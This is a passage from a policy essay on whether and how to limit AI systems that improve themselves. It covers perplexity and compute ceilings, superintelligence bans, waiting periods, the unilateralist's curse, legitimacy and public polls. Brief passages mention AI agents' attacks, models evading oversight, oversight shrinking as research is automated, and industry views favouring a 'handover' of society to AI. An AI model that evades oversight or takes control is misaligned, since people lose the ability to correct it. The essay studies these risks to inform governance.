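A developer can track this measure during training and stop before a model reaches the limit. It also accounts for better algorithms, which a limit on computing power misses. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers it to compute for that reason but doubts that it is exactly right.

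Pachocki acknowledges weaknesses in a limit based on perplexity. Developers use different test texts, so their scores are not yet comparable. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, small drops in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in ability. Most seriously, perplexity doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning made models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. A company could therefore reach the limit and keep making its AI more capable by other means without changing its official score. Pachocki recommends using other measurements alongside perplexity, which helps, but each one gives companies something else to dispute.

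While the ceiling holds, people give up whatever needs a more capable system, possibly including some cures, but they keep a better chance of understanding what AI is doing and so of correcting it. OpenAI's proposal and Amodei's fifth principle both let AI advance in stages, each of which begins when safety measures are good enough. Neither names a level that AI may never pass, but either would still limit AI as long as somebody could hold it at one stage, perhaps for decades.

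### Banning superintelligence until conditions hold

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a blanket ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably and strong public support for building it. A proof of safety would therefore not lift the ban if most people still didn't want superintelligence built.

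Because the statement's ban applies to superintelligence and not to RSI itself, a laboratory could run full RSI without breaking it as long as its systems stayed below superintelligence. But nobody can say in advance which generation of systems would cross that line. To enforce the ban, governments would need an earlier line that they could observe, such as the size of a training run or the use of AI to build successors without supervision.

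Large training runs are easier to find because they need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, but finding them gets harder as algorithms improve. If the efficiency of algorithms keeps tripling every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate it has, a developer will need only 1/81 of the computing power to get the same result after four years. Regulators who enforced a ban by monitoring a few giant data centres would later have to monitor far smaller ones, or stop research on better algorithms too.

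The demand for scientific consensus can't be met until scientists agree on what would make superintelligence safe, and Conitzer's working group shows how far they are from agreeing. Its leader wanted a list of specific, achievable conditions for starting RSI. One member said he couldn't imagine any reasonable list and declined to take part. Over two sessions, the rest filled a spreadsheet with conditions, assuming that several would probably have to hold at once. An outside team could test one of them, whether computer networks had become harder to break into, but no test exists for another, a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity. Conitzer would first want a clear way to think about what RSI might lead to, which he says nobody has.

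A long list of conditions can amount to a ban even if nobody voted for one. If there are ten conditions, and each independently has an 80% chance of being met by 2035, the chance that all ten are met by then is about 11%. People who propose conditions should therefore say which are essential. Anyone who thinks they all are is in effect arguing for a very long ban. They may be right, but they should defend it as a ban.

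Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI is neither feasible nor desirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei believes it can, or of how he would find out that he was wrong. He would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. The question is useful because a pause that included China would address the first reason but not the other two.

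### Preparing before anyone slows down

More than 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies have signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they ask for less than any of these limits. In the passage Fist and Khan quote, they ask the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to slow automated AI research on purpose. They do not ask anyone to use those tools to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages in support, which was easy because the letter required nothing of them.

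Fist and Khan say the letter rests on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that an option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. They take the first claim seriously and cite a simple METR forecast in which AI can do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. They are less sure how much this would speed up progress. In the worst case they consider, jumps in capability like the one that came with Claude Mythos might happen every week or every day. Companies also use their best models for weeks or months before the public gets them, so faster progress could leave one company far ahead of everyone else.

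Because of that uncertainty, they want the government to prepare now and decide later. Their argument relies on the value of keeping options open, but the tools may not be ready in time. If they take three years to build and full recursive self-improvement arrives in two, the government never gets the option. Until the tools are ready, builders continue under whatever policy they have, including one that sets no limits. A waiting period could fill that gap, because companies can start one before the better tools are ready.

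### Benefits, promises and incumbents

Opponents of limits can point out that every limit delays something good. Bostrom's method for weighing delay, which counts only people now alive, gives a rough idea of how much a delay must reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. If 90-day waits over six generations put off life-extending medicine by the full 540 days, they would have to lower that risk by three to four percentage points. For Anthropic's 84 days, about half a point would be enough. A waiting period would probably do less harm than these figures imply, because it restricts only the use of a new model in AI research, and a hospital could use the same model on its first day. The objection is much stronger against a ban on superintelligence, which would keep the most capable systems from everyone.

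Unverifiable promises are a harder problem. Anthropic has offered treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model for a pause, according to Scientific American, and says that laboratories would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down. Inspectors could count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions from outside. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he doubted the company's call was genuine, and thought Amodei wanted to go "full speed ahead". The delay to pretraining since then is some evidence against his view. OpenAI's difficulty is in verifying what others do. It says that it paused work on its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

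According to InfoCom, Amodei concluded that one company breaking a voluntary commitment is enough to endanger the public. This is a good argument for a law, but not for doing nothing until there is one. When inspectors can check only part of a promise, companies can still keep that part, and each has a reason to let evaluators in if it wants its rivals to believe it.

Limits may also favour the companies already ahead. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a short blog post, notes that a pause would be convenient for a firm earning billions of dollars, since the revenue would continue. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, as saying that rules made for laboratories that can afford large legal teams let incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers.

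Anthropic gave such critics some evidence in June. Willison (2026) quotes the system card for Claude Fable 5, in which the company said it would make the model less useful to people building rival frontier models, without telling users. Anthropic dropped the policy after an outcry from researchers. While the policy lasted, the company was restricting other people's use of Claude to build better AI, but not its own.

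The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison also quotes, proposed the reverse. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would not use it for frontier research, but everyone else could. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance, but a laboratory just behind the leader could use the leader's model to overtake it. Howard's rule would still stop a leader from using its best model to pull further ahead, and Amodei's waiting period would have a milder form of the same effect. The wait would mainly affect whoever is in front, because a company that is only catching up has no frontier-advancing model to hold back. It would therefore shrink the leader's advantage, which a full pause would preserve.

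Exempting small companies is the usual way to protect newcomers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework that Anthropic published in June, which would bind only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most start-ups would be exempt, which answers much of Le Pogam's complaint. But a start-up that spent $900 million a year on self-improving AI and sold nothing would also be exempt. Conitzer names four young companies that work on recursive self-improvement, so somebody might use this gap. Anthropic proposes to review the thresholds at least once a year and eventually base them on what a model can do, which would be a better test for companies that develop self-improving AI.

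## Who should decide

Anyone who decides whether to limit self-improving AI is deciding for everyone else too. In December 2025, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told The Guardian that humanity would have to decide by 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful, which he called in some ways "the ultimate risk". But humanity has no way to vote on this. For now, AI companies are making the decision gradually, as they hand more of their research to AI.

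Whether a laboratory has the right to make this decision is separate from whether it decides well. Suppose a laboratory started full recursive self-improvement without asking anyone, and this led to a cure for leukaemia and harmed no one. People could be glad of the cure and still object that the laboratory had no right to risk their lives.

### Knowledge, property, votes and consent

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave perhaps the best argument for obeying experts. He held that a person normally has authority over others if they would do better by following that person's instructions than by working things out themselves. A drug regulator has this kind of authority, because people would take harmful drugs more often if they ignored it. By that test, AI researchers might have a good claim to decide about recursive self-improvement, and a superhuman AI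 would have a better one. But Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Most people would put marriage in that category, and the future of humanity probably belongs there too.

David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy, asks experts who want to rule, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" AI researchers also disagree widely about the danger, and engineering knowledge can't settle whether a much longer life is worth a one-in-five chance of extinction.

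Companies that own their chips and models may take risks with that property, but not with other people's lives. Even Robert Nozick, one of the strongest modern defenders of property rights, thought people could forbid an activity that endangered them if they compensated anyone the ban disadvantaged. On that view, a society could stop a laboratory from pursuing full RSI but might owe it compensation.

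Governments can cite elections as their authority to decide. But majority decisions are fair partly because the losers can reverse them if they win next time, and they may never be able to reverse the launch of an AI built to improve itself without limit. Many constitutions require more than a simple majority for changes that are hard to undo. Amending the US Constitution, for example, takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and launching such an AI would be harder to undo than any amendment.

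Everyone's consent would be the best justification for building AI that improves itself without limit, but eight billion people will never agree unanimously on anything, so Häggström asks only for a solid majority. Builders sometimes suggest that people would agree if they understood the benefits, but companies and governments can ask the public instead of presuming its consent. A surgeon may presume that an unconscious patient would want treatment only because nobody can ask the patient.

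### Who counts as affected

In *After the Revolution?* (1970), the political scientist Robert Dahl discussed the principle that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. Robert Nozick objected that being affected is not enough. If four men propose to a woman, her answer may change all their lives, but nobody thinks all five should vote on whom she marries. The objection works because none of the men has a right to marry her, whereas people do have a right not to be killed. So a narrower principle that gives a say to those whose basic rights are at risk still covers everyone alive.

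In a 2007 paper, Robert Goodin pointed out that the principle of giving a vote to everyone affected by a decision is circular. Who is affected depends on what the voters decide, so nobody can draw up the list of voters first. He proposed including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which on many questions means nearly the whole world. That seems about right for a decision on unlimited self-improvement, though it would be absurd for a vote on parking charges.

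People in other countries therefore have a strong claim to a say. Mail & Guardian's *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026), a South African commentary, warns that RSI could change "who remains in charge" and calls for regulators to have the power to act before AI autonomy becomes irreversible. South Africans would face the same risk of extinction as Californians, but they elect nobody who could stop a laboratory in San Francisco. A world vote might still not favour caution, because people in poor countries have more to gain from cheap medicine and, as Bostrom pointed out, less time to wait for it.

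Future people can't vote, and the decision would partly determine who they are. If AI changes how people live, different couples will meet and have different children, a problem Derek Parfit made famous. The people who would exist after a launch are mostly not those who would exist without one, so there is no single future electorate to consult. Someone can still speak for what almost any of them would want, such as being alive and being free to change what they inherit. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, though the commissioner can only advise public bodies and review their work.

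AI systems might also have a claim, if any of them can suffer or have interests of their own. But giving them votes would give too much power to the companies that run them. Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI's compute could already do the daily work of about 20 million researchers. If each of those AI researchers had a vote, one company would control more votes than Romania has people, and it could train the voters to agree with it. It would be better to treat AI systems as we usually treat children and animals, whose interests people should weigh without letting them vote.

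Some people in the industry expect AI to govern. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation with someone at a large AI laboratory who thought that rule by a benevolent AI was the only option left once superintelligence arrived, and that nobody could now stop it. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, quotes an Axios report that this view is common inside Anthropic, at least for some decisions, and that executives elsewhere increasingly oppose it. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has disavowed the view. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

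Raz's exception is the best reply to those who would hand control to an AI. Even if an AI governed better than people do, people might reasonably prefer to govern themselves. Any decision to hand over control would have to be theirs. An employee who treats the handover as settled is relying on a forecast, which doesn't show that people have agreed to it.

### When one optimist is enough

Suppose five laboratories could each start unlimited self-improvement, and that doing so would be a disaster. Each studies the question honestly and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five get it right is 0.9^5, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead.

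Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They assume that every actor cares only about the common good, yet the most optimistic actor still decides for all of them. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, begins with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner has bid more than anyone else thought the item was worth and so may well have paid too much.

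A laboratory that is alone in thinking a launch is safe should therefore doubt its own judgement. Suppose safety and disaster seemed equally likely at the start, and each of five laboratories reaches the right answer 90% of the time. If one concludes that the launch is safe and the other four conclude that it isn't, one of the four cancels out the optimist. Each of the remaining three multiplies the odds of disaster by nine, which makes them 729 to 1 (9^3). Even a laboratory that was right 99% of the time would have only about a 1.5% chance of being right if four laboratories with 90% accuracy disagreed with it.

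Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages acting alone in such cases, and describe three ways to follow it. People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they can't talk, each can correct for the curse privately, as in the calculation above. Or they can defer to a rule or an institution, such as a majority vote, even when they disagree with the result.

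The table compares three voting rules for the same five laboratories. The last column is for a case in which a launch would be good and each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous.

| Rule | Chance that a disastrous launch goes ahead | Chance that a good launch goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five may launch | 41% | over 99.9% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 99% |
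| All five must agree | 0.001% | 59% |

Giving everyone a veto nearly eliminates the danger but blocks 41% of good launches, because one mistaken veto is enough to stop a launch. The problem gets much worse with more voters. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had a veto and wrongly used it on only 1% of good launches, a good launch would have a 14% chance of going ahead.

Majority rule looks best in the table, but two assumptions make it look better than it is. The first is that the laboratories err independently. Laboratories that use similar methods and tests may all make the same mistake, and if there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw misleads all five, the chance that a majority approves a disastrous launch rises from 0.9% to nearly 6%. The second is that the decision is final, when the laboratories could vote again. If they judged the matter afresh every year for ten years,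 the chance that they would approve a disastrous launch at some point would be about 8% under majority rule and 0.01% under unanimity. A good launch would win unanimous approval after 1.7 years on average.

A veto does much less harm if people reconsider it regularly, which favours strict rules for an irreversible launch. In practice, though, the same state may veto the launch every year. A state that gains from delay has no reason to re-examine the evidence, and neither does one that thinks no evidence could ever be enough.

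Critics think the principle would do harm if people applied it widely. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* recommends Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's paper but points out that they concede history doesn't clearly support conformity. Many reformers and scientists acted against the opinion of nearly everyone around them, and the world is better for it. But society could have survived most of their mistakes. It can tolerate a thousand cranks if one of them turns out to be right and the others do little damage, but a single mistaken launch of unlimited RSI might end it for good.

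### The companies

The companies have a practical claim to decide, because they understand their systems best, learn of problems first, and can stop a training run the same day. They have also used this power. OpenAI paused training after its agents' attacks, and Anthropic has delayed its next model.

AI companies also have a conflict of interest. Outlook India notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive warned that AI was advancing too fast, though it found no evidence that he had timed the warning to help the sale. The sale also shows that the company has to answer to investors. *Iron Makes Iron* (Hyperdimensional, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Investors could use that warning to decide whether to risk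 their money, but everyone else who read it had no comparable way to decline the risk.

O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) criticises the industry's claim that superintelligence is inevitable and that only its builders can keep people safe from it. If both parts of this claim were true, nobody would need to ask permission to build superintelligence. Neither has been established, and a company that believes them has a reason not to look for evidence against them. Piper's *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026) says people might expect laboratories to increase human oversight after incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, but the laboratories intend to automate so much that oversight must shrink. Piper wants governments to regulate the laboratories. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*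 (2026) reports that on 18 November a group of prominent people went further and condemned Anthropic.

Employees also have some power. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so the warning probably cost him money, which makes it more credible than one from someone who stayed and got richer. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, credits Coxon's post and resignation with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream.

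Coxon refused to take part by resigning, but he got no say in what the company did next. Resignations may even make a laboratory less cautious. If 30 of 100 researchers are seriously worried and ten of them leave, the worried share falls from 30% to 22%. The unilateralist's curse then operates within the laboratory as well, because those left to judge each launch are more optimistic on average.

### National governments

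Unlike a company, a government can bind every developer in its territory and punish those who disobey, and voters can remove it. The United States matters most because the leading laboratories are there, but its federal government has so far mostly declined to decide. In late September, Donald Trump and about twenty senior technology executives agreed on voluntary measures, including independent evaluations of models and regular meetings to settle on good practice, with no binding federal rules, according to El Balad's *استطلاع*. Because the measures are voluntary, a company that is more optimistic than the others can still go ahead.

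Trump says he refuses a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". By contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill in September to ban the development of superintelligence, and in November Representative Yassamin Ansari called for both a pause on advanced AI and a ban. Congress had passed no AI law of this kind as of 30 October, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

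Most product law applies when a company sells something, but full RSI could happen entirely inside a laboratory before any sale. California has closed part of this gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model evades their oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks, by default every three months. However, the law doesn't require them to get the state's permission, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for companies of their size.

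Even some people within the industry support going further. *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that people should keep practical control over how AI develops and supports laws to enforce this worldwide. The essay distinguishes "weak recursion", in which a technology helps to make more of itself as iron tools help to make iron, from handing control of the process to AI. It warns that frightened legislators may ban weak recursion to prevent that handover, and so block ordinary research in fields such as medicine. A law that required human approval between generations of AI would avoid that mistake if it defined a generation carefully. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research, which tests AI for dangerous behaviour, has asked governments to start by collecting reports on how much of their research companies have already automated.

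Even a perfectly democratic American law would not have full authority over this decision, because Americans are about 4% of the people at risk. A government can fairly forbid its own companies to endanger foreigners, but it has much less right to accept that danger on their behalf.

### Agreements between states

Agreements between states would cover more of those affected, and one between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers. In September, the two governments announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and to have a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents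 (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition, though it is a thin source for so large a claim. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) is more specific, citing Bessent as saying the two leaders agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. China's state news agency says Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

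Nothing in these accounts limits AI research, so a laboratory in either country could automate the design of its next model without violating anything they describe. The incident channel could still be useful, because each side needs a way to learn that the other is in trouble, but news sent after an incident doesn't stop a launch. The two governments also remain suspicious of each other. Washington tightened its restrictions on chip exports just before the summit, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, had described Amodei's plan for pacing as a way to hold back China's AI.

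The two presidents can speak for at most about a fifth of humanity, and Chinese voters did not choose theirs. In September, a group of heads of state issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which at least involved more countries. In *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's response, Mark Brakel (2026) urged people to press companies to limit their use of RSI immediately. Countries without a leading laboratory have few other means of influence, unless they supply something the laboratories need.

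### What the public says

Opinion polls are the nearest thing to evidence of what the people at risk want, and pollsters ran a great many in the autumn of 2026. The results depend heavily on who paid for the polls and how the questions were worded.

*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, according to the institute's full analysis (2025). The sponsor's campaigning is a reason for suspicion, but later polls by others point the same way. Mousicos describes one by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, which defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Quinnipiac University's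 *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents a choice of four speeds of development. The company Public First asked people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States about a pause in a poll for Politico, as IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports.

| Poll | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, late September 2026 | 1,000 registered US voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |
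| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | US adults | Stop powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated; slow down for the same purpose; keep the current pace; go faster | 30%, 47%, 14%, 5% |
| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | Over 2,000 adults in each of six countries | AI is advanced enough and needs a pause; keep building more powerful models for their benefits | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue |

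Other surveys also show a preference for slower development. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 American adults, found that people wanted to slow development but not stop it.

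Both sides could easily claim a mandate from Quinnipiac's poll. Campaigners for restraint can correctly say that 77% want AI to slow down or stop, and their opponents can correctly say that 66% chose something other than stopping. People also want things that conflict. El Balad reports from the same poll that 81% would put safety ahead of staying in the lead, while 69% think it important to keep competing with China.

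Voters' support for a ban on more powerful AI systems depends on the alternative they are offered. The AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). When they had to choose between safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems, they chose standards by 66% to 21%. When the only alternative to a temporary ban was no rules at all, they chose the ban by 63% to 17% (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*). Most seem to like standards best, a ban second and no rules least, but anyone who reported only the second result could claim that nearly two-thirds of voters want a ban.

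None of these results concerns AI that builds its own successors, and a person can oppose superintelligence without having any view on whether 60 days is long enough to wait between generations. The six countries in the Politico poll contain only about 8% of the world's population. Respondents also answer in seconds, usually without hearing the other side, and bear no responsibility for their answers.

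For these reasons, a poll can't authorise a launch or a ban, but it can undermine a claim to speak for the public. A company that says it is building superintelligence for humanity's sake has to explain why most of the voters Bryson Gillette polled don't want it to, and why 74% of Americans in Quinnipiac's poll have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Polls can also suggest who people would accept as a decision-maker. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 American citizens early in 2026, in which 52% wanted the federal government to lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% weren't sure.

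### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly tries to find out what people would think if they had time to learn. Organisers choose members by lottery so that they resemble the population, let them question experts from every side over several weekends, and ask them to vote on recommendations. In Ireland, 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, spent five weekends on abortion, a subject politicians had avoided for decades. They recommended a more liberal law, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters approved the constitutional change that made it possible.

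An assembly of people chosen by lottery could answer the questions about self-improving AI that experts have no special right to answer, such as how much risk of extinction is worth a given chance of ending disease. Its members would not be selling shares or running for election. But they would still depend on experts for the facts, so whoever picked the experts would have a lot of influence and could probably steer the assembly to a particular result.

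A world assembly's larger weakness is its lack of power. The Irish recommendation took effect because a parliament and then the voters acted on it, but a world assembly has no parliament to act on its recommendations. In 2021, before the climate summit in Glasgow, organisers held a Global Assembly of 100 people from around the world, and hardly anyone outside the summit noticed. A lottery for a similar assembly on AI would give about 18 of the 100 seats to Indians, 17 to Chinese people and four to Americans. That is a fair sample of the people at risk, but the US government would be unlikely to obey an assembly with so few Americans.

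An assembly could have more influence if a launch already needed somebody else's approval. For example, a national law could forbid full RSI until a regulator had assessed the danger and accepted the safety case, and an assembly of citizens had decided that the remaining risk was worth running. If each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a disastrous launch, both would do so 1% of the time. If each also had an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing a good launch, 81% of good launches would still pass at the first attempt. Either body should be able to block a launch on its own, because people can reconsider a refusal the next year.
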